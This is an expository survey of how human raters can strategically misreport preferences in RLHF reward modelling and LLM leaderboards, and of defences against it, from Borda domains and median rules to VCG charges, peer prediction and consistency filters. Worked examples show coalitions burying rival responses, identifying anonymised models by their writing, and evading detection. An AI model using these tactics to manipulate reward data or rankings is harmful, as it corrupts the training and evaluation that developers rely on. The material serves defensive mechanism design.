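Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi (2006), in *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, look for sets of rankings within which nobody can manipulate the Borda count. They start from one ranking and add all its cyclic shifts. For example, starting from x, y, z adds y, z, x and z, x, y, which gives the three rankings of the circular profile. With m options, the resulting m rankings form a *cyclic permutation domain*.

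On such a domain, the order of two options determines how many others lie between them. With three options x, y and z, raters who prefer x to y always rank x one step above y, while those who prefer y always rank y two steps above x. Borda satisfies modified IIA, which allows the collective ranking of two options to depend only on their order and the gap between them in each rater's ranking. Since the order determines the gap here, Borda also satisfies Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

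If a rater prefers x to y, an honest ballot gives x the largest lead over y that any permitted ballot can give. No false ballot can therefore help x overtake y, and neither can any combination of false ballots from raters who all prefer x to y. Borda is thus strategyproof on this domain, and coalitions cannot manipulate it either, provided that a fixed order breaks ties.

For example, suppose 40 raters rank the options x, y, z from best to worst, another 35 rank them y, z, x, and 25 rank them z, x, y. The Borda scores are 105 for x, 110 for y and 85 for z, so y wins. The 25 raters like y least and would prefer x. If they all report x, y, z instead, x and y each gain 25 points and y still wins. If they could report x, z, y, six of them would be enough to elect x, but that ranking is outside the domain.

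Barbie and colleagues prove that, under a weak richness condition, the cyclic permutation domains are the only ones on which Borda satisfies IIA. They are also the only rich domains on which Borda is strategyproof however ties are broken, though with well-chosen tie-breaking it is strategyproof on some others. Puppe and Tasnádi, in *Nash implementable domains for the Borda count*, describe them as exactly the maximal domains on which Borda is strategyproof.

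*Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality and the Borda count* (2024) replaces the richness condition with a requirement that the domain be non-dictatorial. Borda then satisfies IIA if and only if the domain is *hierarchically cyclic*, which means that it groups options into blocks and that the rankings within each block are either cyclic shifts or at most two different orders. In the 100-rater example, A and B form a block of two in the honest ballots. If everyone must rank A and B above C and D, nobody can put another option between A and B, and Borda reduces to a majority vote between them.

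These domains are very small. A cyclic permutation domain contains 4 of the 24 rankings of four options and 10 of the 3,628,800 rankings of ten. The developer must also know the domain in advance and reject all other ballots.

Carlstein (2020), in *Exploring Weak Strategy-Proofness in Voting Theory*, an undergraduate thesis that Maskin supervised, sets out a theorem by Partha Dasgupta and Maskin about three-option domains in which each option comes second on some permitted ranking. On these domains, only the Borda count and Condorcet's method can satisfy Pareto, anonymity and neutrality while withstanding misreporting by coalitions of any size. The Borda count does so only on the cyclic domain, and if even one more ranking is added to that domain, no rule meets all the conditions. On the remaining domains, only Condorcet's method can meet them. Carlstein proves that the result still holds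 if the rule has to withstand only arbitrarily small coalitions.

### A median for reward models

RLHF involves many features of a response, so a single line is rarely enough. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to this setting with an algorithm they call the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. Each of k raters labels n pairs of responses, and rewards are again weighted sums of d features. The algorithm has four steps:

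1. Estimate a separate vector of weights from each rater's labels.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate. Its radius is proportional to √((d + log(k/δ))/n), where δ is the chance of error that the developer accepts.
3. Choose one vector from each set and take the median of each weight separately. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a set of median vectors.
4. Find each policy's lowest average reward under any of these median vectors, and choose the policy whose lowest reward is highest.

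Suppose three raters judge responses by whether they cite sources and whether they include a warning. Response a does neither, b only includes a warning, c only cites sources, and d does both.

| Rater | Value of sources | Value of a warning | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | b, d, a, c |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | a, b, c, d |

If the developer knows these weights exactly, the medians are −1 for sources and −1 for warnings, so the algorithm chooses a. Rater 1 wants sources, but reporting 400 instead of 4 doesn't change the median. Pretending to like warnings would add a warning, which rater 1 doesn't want.

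### The hyperrectangle assumption

This argument requires that the developer can set each feature independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average features of all possible policies fill a *hyperrectangle*, a box with one dimension per feature. The four responses above satisfy this, since mixing them gives every combination of rates for sources and warnings. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if that median is negative, so raters in effect decide each feature by majority vote.

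The median rule's protection against misreporting can fail when one response has more of one feature but less of another. For example, suppose response p has features (½, ½), response q has features (¾, 0), and three raters have weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). The median weights are (0.5, 0.4), which give p a score of 0.45 and q a score of 0.375, so the rule chooses p. The first rater prefers q, which they value at 0.75, to p, which they value at 0.7. By reporting weights of (1, 0), this rater lowers the second median to 0 and gets q. The misreport raises the rater's reward by 0.05 and reduces the group's total reward from 1.7 to 1.5.

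Language models probably face many such trade-offs. For example, a response cannot be both as short and as thorough as possible, so a developer would have to choose features that the model can vary separately.

### The bound on a rater's gain

Even in a box, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof because labels are noisy. Suppose a rater slightly likes warnings and holds the deciding vote. The confidence set may extend below zero, and the pessimistic fourth step may then leave warnings out. The rater can prevent this by labelling as if they liked warnings much more.

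Theorem 4.1 of Kleine Buening and colleagues limits what rater i can gain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is at most a constant times

κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Halving this limit takes about four times as many labels from the rater. The factor κᵢ measures how poorly the pairs shown to rater i cover the possible policies. It is the largest value of √(zᵀΣᵢ⁻¹z) over all policies, where z is the policy's average feature vector and Σᵢ records how much the two responses in each of the rater's pairs differ on each feature.

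In the example with sources and warnings, κᵢ is 2 if half of a rater's pairs differ only in sources and half only in warnings. If only 2% of the pairs differ in warnings, κᵢ rises to about 7.1, and the developer needs about 13 times as many labels for the same guarantee. The rater cannot influence κᵢ, because it depends on the pairs and not on the rater's answers.

Ordinary guarantees for RLHF require labels to cover only the best policy. If that policy never includes warnings, the developer can learn it without learning much about how raters value them. A guarantee that no rater gains by lying has to hold whatever the other raters report, and their reports could make warnings the deciding issue. Each rater's labels must therefore cover every policy that could result. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that if the guarantee only has to hold when everyone else is honest, it is enough to cover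 the policy the algorithm chooses when all raters report truthfully.

Raters may still exaggerate, but they have no good reason to reverse a preference. A *weakly dominant* strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the other raters report. Under any such strategy here, raters keep the sign of each weight and may increase its size but not reduce it, and the welfare guarantee stays the same.

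### What the median gives up

Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the loss in average welfare, compared with the best policy, to a constant times

√(d log(k/δ) / k) + k √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × C

where C measures how well the raters' data cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and the second comes from estimation error. To keep the second term from growing as raters are added, the number of labels per rater must grow in proportion to k². The total number of labels then grows in proportion to k³, so doubling the number of raters requires about eight times as much labelling.

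The first term shrinks as k grows only if the median weights approach the average weights. The supporting lemma assumes that extreme weights are rare, which isn't enough. Suppose a large population contains equal numbers of raters like 1, 2 and 3 in the table. Their average weight on each feature is ⅓, but both medians are −1. The algorithm chooses a, which is worth 0 to the average rater, over d, which is worth ⅔, even with more raters or more labels. The claimed convergence to the best policy therefore needs a further condition, such as weights distributed symmetrically around their average.

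### Impact and menus

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep the assumption that rewards are weighted sums of features but drop the box. They consider a model that will answer many queries, each of which is a choice between two responses. For query z, let α_z be the difference between the two responses' features. A model with weights θ picks the first response with probability σ(α_z·θ), where σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry model. Its *impact* is the average over queries of

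α_z (σ(α_z·θ) − ½)

In the earlier example, the impact has two components. One measures how much more often the model's answers cite sources than answers picked by coin toss do, and the other measures the same for including warnings. A rater's welfare is the sum of these components, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature. Welfare is therefore linear in impact but not in the model's weights.

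Each query lets the model move the impact some distance along α_z in either direction, and the possible impacts are the sums of these movements. They form a box only when each query varies a single feature.

In this setting, Wojtowicz and colleagues use menus to characterise strategyproof rules, following earlier work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. A rule is strategyproof if and only if it gives each rater their favourite item from a menu that depends only on the other raters' reports. Under such a rule, a rater who lies can only get a different item from the same menu, which they like no better. Conversely, if a rule is strategyproof, the menu is everything the rater could obtain by varying their report.

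The Borda count fails this test. In the 100-rater example, suppose two of A's supporters have already buried B, and ties go to B. A third supporter then has both A and B on their menu. They prefer A and can get it by burying B, but voting honestly gives them B.

The menu condition is exact, but it doesn't provide a list of strategyproof rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that characterising these rules explicitly remains an open problem even for lotteries over a finite set of options, so they study particular families of rules.

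### A separate vote on each query

One family of rules decides each query by a separate vote. Each rater votes for one response, and the rule turns the votes into a probability of giving each response. A response's probability must never fall when it gains a vote, and a response that receives every vote must be given with certainty. Majority voting meets both conditions.

Every such rule is strategyproof because a rater's welfare is a sum over queries, and their vote on one query affects only that query. A rater therefore does best by supporting the response they prefer on each query.

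Voting separately on each query also restores independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the choice between A and B depends only on the votes between A and B. In the 100-rater example with majority votes, the three raters who bury B vote against their own preferences on two queries without changing any result.

The drawback is that the majority's choices can form a cycle, as they do on the circular profile, so the votes don't settle which response to give when all three are available. If the three queries are equally common, every rater's welfare is also the same as with random answers, because each response wins one of its two comparisons, as it would on average by chance. A single model can match that welfare by giving all three responses equal scores, but it cannot reproduce the majority's choices.

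These rules also ignore how strongly raters prefer one response to another. Suppose 99 raters value response A 1 unit above response B, and one rater values B 100 units above A. Choosing B would be better by 1 unit in total, but the majority chooses A.

### Random dictatorship in one model

In a *random dictatorship*, the developer draws a rater at random, with chances fixed in advance, and gives the answer that rater prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that drawing a new rater for every query has the same expected impact as drawing one for all queries. Random dictatorship can therefore also be treated as a vote on each query, where a response's probability of being chosen is its share of the weighted votes.

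The developer doesn't have to keep a separate model for every rater. They can estimate each rater's weights, work out which response that rater would choose on each query, average the votes, and find one set of model weights with the same impact as that average. Such a set exists whenever this target impact lies in the interior of the set of possible impacts. If the target is on the boundary, a single model can only approach it. This happened with the honest labels in the 100-rater example, where the fitted scores grew without limit.

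The equation for the last step is the first-order condition of the unpenalized Bradley–Terry fit. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF becomes a random dictatorship when raters never answer inconsistently, the choice of raters doesn't depend on the query, and training and deployment use the same mix of queries. Under those conditions, ordinary RLHF is strategyproof.

This result is consistent with the success of burying because the two concern different uses of the scores. Suppose one of A's supporters values A, B, C and D at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the model is asked to choose within each of the six pairs equally often. After three raters bury B, the fitted model chooses A over B 50.9% of the time, which benefits this rater. But it also chooses C and D over B more often, and overall the rater's average value per query falls by 0.015. If the developer instead trains the model to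 give the highest-scoring response, the other pairs no longer matter, and burying B benefits the rater because A has overtaken B.

The protection also fails when raters answer inconsistently, because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every rater then gains by exaggerating. The advantage is small if raters are nearly certain about every query. A developer can remove this advantage by counting only which response each rater prefers, but this requires estimating each rater's preferences accurately from limited labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not address that estimation problem, but the Pessimistic Median of MLEs does.

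### Measured costs

Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of human choices to estimate how much total welfare is lost under an equal-weight random dictatorship. They compared it with the policy that maximises total welfare, using random answers as the baseline for both.

| Dataset | What people chose between | Average split of opinion | Share of welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Patients | 83–17 | 15.7% |
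| Community Alignment | Language-model responses | 80–20 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | 76–24 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Groups of people and animals in trolley problems | About 70–30 | 41.8% |

Losses rise as opinion becomes more divided because a random dictatorship picks the minority's answer with probability equal to the minority's share of raters. If every query split 80–20 and all raters cared equally, the loss would be 40%. The loss on Community Alignment was only 26%, probably because queries with wide agreement account for more of the welfare at stake. In the 80–20 case with raters who care equally, a majority vote on each query would lose nothing, since the majority's choice would also have the highest total value.

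The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. The estimated preferences correctly predicted only 60% of the choices held back from the fitting. Their log loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.005, which is worse than the 0.693 a coin toss would score. Errors of this size make people look more divided than they are, so the Moral Machine figure may be too high. For Community Alignment, which covers 2,387 annotators, the accuracy was about 75%.

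Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested whether assuming linear preferences affected their results. Allowing each feature's value to level off or accelerate improved both measures of fit only for kidney allocation. When choosing the policy with the most total welfare, wrongly assuming linear preferences reduced that welfare by at most 4% in any dataset.

These averages hide differences between people. Some annotators in Community Alignment ended up worse off than they would have been with random answers, although this also happened under ordinary RLHF and under the policy that maximised total welfare. When choices were nearly deterministic, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than either of those two.

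Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best total welfare, which is much worse than anything in the table. This happens when a few raters care intensely about something that nearly everyone else weakly opposes, as in the example with 99 raters against one. The researchers did not find that pattern in the four datasets.

### Single raters and coalitions

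The example of the three raters who disagree about sources and warnings shows how the rules differ. Their values sum to 0 for a, 1 for b, 1 for c and 2 for d. Ties go to the earlier letter.

| Rule | Result with honest reports | One rater alone | Raters 1 and 2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | a, after a tie with b | Rater 2 can elect b | Can elect d |
| Median weight for each feature | a | Cannot gain | Can elect d |
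| Majority vote on each pair | A cycle | Cannot gain | Can trade votes |
| Random dictatorship | a, b or c, with equal chances | Cannot gain | Can give d a ⅔ chance |

Under Borda, rater 2 reports b, d, c, a. This leaves b and c tied on 5 points, and b wins the tie. Under the other three rules, raters 1 and 2 must misreport together to gain. If both claim to like sources and warnings, the medians become positive and d wins, which both prefer to a. Under majority voting on pairs, rater 1 can vote for b over a while rater 2 votes for c over a. Each loses 1 unit on the query they concede, but rater 1 gains 4 on the other and rater 2 gains 3.

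No group of raters can gain by misreporting under the median rule when rankings are single-peaked on a line, or under Borda when rankings come from a cyclic domain. These three raters' rankings meet neither condition. Only the two end options on a line can come last in a single-peaked ranking, but b, c and d each come last for one rater. In a cyclic domain, every ranking is a cyclic shift of the others. Rater 1's ranking is a cyclic shift of rater 3's, but rater 2's is not.

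The median on each feature, votes on each query and random dictatorship allow this kind of trading, but no strategyproof rule, including these three, lets a coalition whose members have identical preferences gain by misreporting. Suppose the members switch to their false reports one at a time. Each switch leaves the member who makes it no better off, and because all members have the same preferences, it leaves the others no better off either. A's 48 supporters in the 100-rater example are such a group, so they would gain nothing under these rules by burying B together. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs is only approximately strategyproof, so each switch can bring a small gain. These gains can add up, so the limit on what a group can gain grows with its size.

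A coalition that wants to trade votes must therefore combine people with different priorities. Under random dictatorship with equal weights, 2% of raters can change at most 2% of the answers, however they coordinate, whereas under majority voting they could decide every query on which the other raters are almost evenly split.

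## Data collection, payments and checks that discourage misreporting

A developer can also keep the Bradley–Terry fit, with its Borda-like order, and make burying harder or less rewarding. A group that wants to help A win by burying B must know that B is A's main rival, be given comparisons between B and weaker responses, and supply enough false labels to overcome B's lead. Its members must also value A's victory more than what they would earn by labelling honestly.

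### Assigning pairs and capping raters

In the 100-rater example, a burier's false labels help A only in comparisons of B with C or D. If the developer assigns pairs at random, these comparisons make up a third of each rater's labels. Raters who can choose or skip pairs can label only these comparisons, so they need a third as many labels to do the same damage. This is why Fleisig and colleagues recommend that leaderboards stop users from viewing many comparisons without voting on them. Random assignment doesn't stop a patient group, whose members can label honestly until B appears beside a weaker response.

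A cap on each rater's share of the labels limits what one person can do. Let d be B's margin over A among honest raters, which is 0.04 when they split 52–48, and let s be the largest share of labels that the developer accepts from one rater. Suppose every pair gets the same number of labels and everyone honestly ranks A and B above the other m − 2 responses. If each burier labels up to the cap, A overtakes B when the number of buriers exceeds

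d / (s(m − 2))

With four responses, this gives the following coalitions.

| Cap on one rater's share | Buriers needed with a 52–48 split | Buriers needed with a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 3 |
| 1% | 3 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 101 |
| 0.01% | 201 | 1,001 |

At every cap, the coalition needs more than 2% of all labels in the closer contest and more than 10% in the other. A cap therefore stops one busy contractor from deciding a close contest alone, but a group can get around it by recruiting more people. One person can also do so by opening several accounts, so the cap depends on identity checks. Fleisig and colleagues expect that with verified logins, manipulation would require many voters to coordinate, but they did not test this.

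### Recruiting raters and fixing the options

Open sign-up lets an organised group decide how much of the pool it fills. Suppose the developer instead invites people at random, the group makes up 1% of the population, and honest opinion in the pool still splits 52–48. With 100 raters, the group has about an 8% chance of getting the three members it needs. With 1,000 raters it needs 21, and the chance falls to about 0.15%. But people can decline invitations, and if the group's members accept three times as often as everyone else, they make up nearly 3% of the pool, which is enough. Quotas by region or political camp stop any one camp from supplying most of the labels, but a coalition that needs only 2% of the pool can fit within one camp's quota.

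The developer can also include fewer of the weaker responses that a group could use to bury B. Dropping D from the 100-rater example raises the number of buriers needed from three to five. Dropping both C and D leaves a majority vote between A and B, in which burying is impossible. Fixing the list before anyone votes also prevents a camp from adding copies of its favourite. For leaderboards, Fleisig and colleagues suggest not accepting many similar models at once, but a company could still submit models that differ in style and beat the same rivals. Whoever decides which responses to leave out as hopeless or redundant also gains influence over the result.

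### Hiding the contest and publishing the rule

People manipulate more when they can see the other ballots, as they did in the Bonn experiments. A developer can therefore keep scores and running totals private until collection ends, which makes it harder for a group to tell which rival to bury and how many members should bury it.

Hiding the names of the competing systems gives less protection. LMArena removes responses in which a model gives its name, but Fleisig and colleagues identified models from their writing. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, they calculated each candidate's probability of producing the observed response and chose the candidate with the highest, which identified models with more than 80% precision. For models available only through a company's interface, they generated a response from each candidate and compared the texts, which was less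 accurate but better than chance. A manipulator using their simple voting rule needs to recognise only the model it wants to promote, and a company can run the more accurate test on its own model. In reward-model training, hiding names hardly helps, because a group that wants more refusals can recognise them by reading the responses.

Keeping the aggregation rule secret is less useful than keeping the running totals secret. Bradley–Terry fitting is standard, so a group of raters can guess that burying will help even if they aren't told the rule. Hiding the rule also prevents outsiders from checking how the developer combined the labels, and it makes payments less effective, because they influence only raters who know how to earn them. The best compromise is probably to publish the rule and withhold the running totals until collection ends.

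### Charging groups for influence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a provider that fine-tunes one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals with different specialties. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which the provider scales so that, for example, the highest reward is 1. The provider trains the model to maximise the total reported value minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Sun and colleagues prove that without charges, a group that sees some value in every response, but doesn't value them all equally, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report.

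Their remedy adapts the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) payment from auction theory, which charges each participant for the harm its report does to the others. If W₋ᵢ is the total reported value to every group except i, minus the training penalty, then group i pays

W₋ᵢ(model trained without i's report) − W₋ᵢ(model trained with it)

Suppose two groups of equal size choose between responses A and B, with the training penalty left out. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.6, while group 2 values A at 0.3 and B at 1. If both report honestly, B wins by 1.6 to 1.3 and group 1 pays nothing. If group 1 instead reports a value of 0 for B, A wins by 1.3 to 1. Group 1 gains 0.4 from the change but must pay the 0.7 that group 2 loses, so it ends up 0.3 worse off than if it had reported honestly.

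Sun and colleagues tested the charge on the language model Llama 2 7B. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In a second task, the groups wanted summaries with different qualities. Without charges, a group gained by overstating its size or by exaggerating how far its preferences differed from the other group's. With charges, honest reports gave the best result in every case they tried. These trials used two groups with invented sizes, and the provider chose from a limited set of blended models instead of training a new one for every report.

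Calculating exact charges for n groups takes n additional training runs, one without each group. The provider can avoid these runs by comparing checkpoints from the main run, but honest reporting is then no longer guaranteed to be a group's best strategy. Stopping the additional runs early preserves the guarantee, but the provider may have to pay a group. Errors in the reported rewards weaken the guarantee only slightly. If no reward is off by more than ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying.

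The guarantee covers only one group at a time, and two groups can avoid the charge by misreporting together. Suppose two groups of one member each value A at 1 and B at 0.6, and each member of a third group of three values A at 0.7 and B at 1. On honest reports, B wins 4.2 to 4.1. If both small groups report that B is worthless, A wins 4.1 to 3. Neither pays anything, because removing just one of their reports would still leave A ahead, 3.1 to 3. An interest group could therefore register as two customers and manipulate the result for free.

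The charge must also be in proportion to the group's actual stake. Suppose A is worth 10 to group 1 in the two-group example and B is worth 6, measured in money, but the provider scales the group's report to a maximum of 1. Lying would then gain the group 4 but cost it only 0.7.

### Paying raters by comparing their answers

Charging makes little sense for people whom a developer hires, so most proposals for them adjust their pay instead. *Peer prediction* pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, which avoids the need for a known correct answer. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for pairwise comparisons. Suppose rater i compares a with a′. The developer picks a third option a″, a rater j who compared a″ with a′, and a rater k who compared a″ with a. Each answer s is +1 if the rater preferred the option listed first and −1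 otherwise. Rater i then receives

sᵢsⱼ − sᵢsₖ

The payment rewards agreement with j and penalises agreement with k. If i finds a better than a′, then a is probably the stronger option, so the third option is more likely to beat a′ than to beat a.

In the 100-rater example, suppose rater i compares B with C, and A is the third option. Everyone honestly prefers A to C, and 48% prefer A to B.

| Rater i's label | Expected sᵢsⱼ | Expected sᵢsₖ | Expected payment |
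|---|---|---|---|
| B better than C | 1 | −0.04 | 1.04 |
| C better than B | −1 | 0.04 | −1.04 |

Burying B beneath C therefore costs the rater 2.08 units. That might deter a rater acting alone in a large pool, where one ballot rarely changes the result. But a coalition only has to cover its members' losses. With 10,000 raters, the 201 buriers each give two false labels and lose about 836 units in total, or $84 at 10 cents a unit.

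Someone who honestly prefers C to B loses the same amount as a burier. If that person knows how unusual their view is, they can earn 1.04 instead of −1.04 by lying. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that all raters share the same prior beliefs and receive noisy signals about the same underlying qualities. Under this assumption, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no rater can earn more by changing strategy while everyone else stays honest. No other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more, but raters earn just as much if they all reverse every label. Chen and colleagues also tested the payments on data about sushi and music preferences, which didn't fully satisfy their assumptions, and the payments still favoured honest reports.

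*Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, treats minorities better. It asks raters for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and equals

log(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half of the respondents give a certain answer. If they had predicted 25%, the answer is surprisingly common and earns log 2, or 0.69. If they had predicted 75%, it earns −0.41. A minority can therefore earn a good score if it is larger than people expected.

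An unexpected coalition can earn a good score in the same way. If the other raters predict that 1% will say they prefer C to B, but 3% say so to bury B, each burier earns log 3, or about 1.10, on that part of the score. The honest answer earns about −0.02. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the conditions for Prelec's guarantee, including a shared prior, a large group, and answers that are independent once the true state of opinion is known. A coalition that agrees on its answers violates the independence condition.

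Publishing running totals would also make payments less effective at deterring burying. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the gap in score between honest and deceptive answers shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is. If a consultation publishes a running total of 52–48 and everyone predicts it correctly, both answers score zero.

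Experiments give little reason to expect that peer prediction works well by itself. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 study in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game and could see the payoffs. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than people who had no incentive to be honest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, propose checking randomly selected answers against a trusted evaluator and paying for the others unconditionally. They show that this gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes while using fewer trusted evaluations.

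Checking rankings against a trusted evaluator's would catch raters who bury B by ranking it below an obviously worse response. Those raters could instead rank B below a response that some honest people prefer to B and others don't. The evaluator's ranking is then just one more opinion, and paying raters to match it would favour the evaluator's side.

### Weighting raters by past accuracy

A developer can also reward accuracy with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have raters report the probability that one response is better than another. After each round, the developer learns which response customers preferred and multiplies each rater's weight by

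1 − α × (average squared error)

where α sets how quickly weights change. Suppose a rater believes that the chance is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, whereas exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If the rater faces many questions like this, honesty leaves them with about three times as much weight after 100 updates as exaggeration does.

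Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is best for raters who want to maximize their total weight. They also prove that the group's excess error over the best single rater grows only in proportion to √T over T rounds, while with equal weights it can grow in proportion to T. Their simulations used real Reddit posts, with randomly generated rater preferences and correct answers.

The proof assumes that raters care about having weight but not about what they do with it. An interest group would want to give up some weight to influence the results it cares about. Suppose a rater answers 50 questions per round with 70% confidence, but reports 0% on the one question that matters to the group. After 100 updates, this rater has only about 11% less weight than an honest one. A rater who waits until the final round to misreport loses nothing, because no later round remains in which a lower weight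 would matter.

When customers disagree, the scheme also penalizes raters who honestly report a minority view. If 60% of customers prefer a response, a rater who dislikes it and reports 10% has an expected squared error of 0.49. One who reports 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24 and ends up with more than 20 times as much weight after 100 updates. Raters in the minority would lose nearly all their influence unless they predicted the majority's view instead of giving their own. The scheme is reasonable if the developer wants forecasts of customer satisfaction, but not if raters' own views are supposed to shape the model.

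### Filtering out inconsistent raters

A developer can also check labels after collecting them. Rankings alone can't distinguish a burier from an honest rater, so the developer needs other evidence, such as answers to repeated questions or patterns across accounts.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for raters who scored similar material differently. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The same person's scores for two prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

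Removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. These raters may seem consistent because they are strict, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models, so a developer who filters for consistency could change many results without knowing whether the new ones are better.

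Repeated questions can catch careless raters and buriers who forget their instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such questions cannot catch people who apply an unusual interpretation consistently, and a trained burier would look the same as these people. Filtering can even help a coalition by removing honest raters. In the 100-rater example, two buriers leave A and B tied at 248. If a consistency filter removes half of the honest raters from each camp and keeps both buriers, A wins 127 to 124.

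Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance. The researchers suggest repeating a few questions, which costs much less than testing every answer.

### Measuring disagreement within a score

Distributional preference learning looks for disagreement among labels instead of inconsistency in individual raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of scores to each response, in one version as a normal curve and in another as probabilities for a fixed set of scores. They then calculate

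r² = variance of average scores / (variance of average scores + average variance within responses)

An r² of 1 means that the responses explain all the variation in scores. Lower values mean that something missing from the data also affects the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r² for the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, separately and then combined.

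| Training data | r² with a normal curve | r² with fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest when the data mixed the two standards, although the model never learned which standard applied to each label. A developer can therefore use the method to detect a large hidden disagreement. But honest differences of opinion, careless mistakes and deliberate lies all lower r², so a low r² doesn't show which of them is present. A few buriers would probably also change r² much less than the choice between the two versions does.

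Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distributions to make training more cautious by scoring each response at the bottom 1% of its range. With fixed scores, the share of jailbreak prompts on which the model preferred the harmful response fell from 32% to 13%, without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. This is a useful safeguard when some labels indicate real harm, but it also lets a small minority veto a response. If the fitted distributions matched the raters' rankings exactly, two of the 100 raters could pull B's score to the bottom by ranking it last, whereas under ordinary training, burying B takes three.

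### Defending leaderboards

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that leaderboards look for people whose votes always improve the same model's position, since honest votes on unrelated models should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. If each honest vote had an even chance of helping, someone who cast 20 votes would help the model every time only about once in a million. But a group could spread 10,000 votes over 1,000 accounts, leaving ten on each. About one honest voter in 1,000 would show the same pattern over ten votes, so on a site with 100,000 honest voters the test would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Manipulators could also avoid detection by mixing in some honest votes.

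Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight to stop manipulators from flooding a leaderboard with prompts that suit one model. Adding thousands of Hungarian prompts would not increase the weight of Hungarian. However, equal weights would let manipulators gain influence with few votes by targeting a small group. Their dataset covers about 40 languages, so a language with 20 votes would count for about 2.5% of the result.

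Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the fit, based on the *Dowdall rule*, which gives 1/r points for place r on a ballot. Their version ranks models by their head-to-head results, then gives less weight to wins by models near the bottom. At the setting they preferred, a win for the model in 40th place counts about 27% as much as a win for the leader. This should weaken burying, which relies on votes for weaker models, but they tested it only against added models. The largest gain from ten added copies fell from 15 places to eight, while the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

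Elections provide some evidence too. Political scientists have found the same tactics under Nauru's Dowdall rule as under Kiribati's Borda count, but with much less apparent effect. On a leaderboard, the reweighting would also reduce the influence of users who honestly prefer a low-ranked model.
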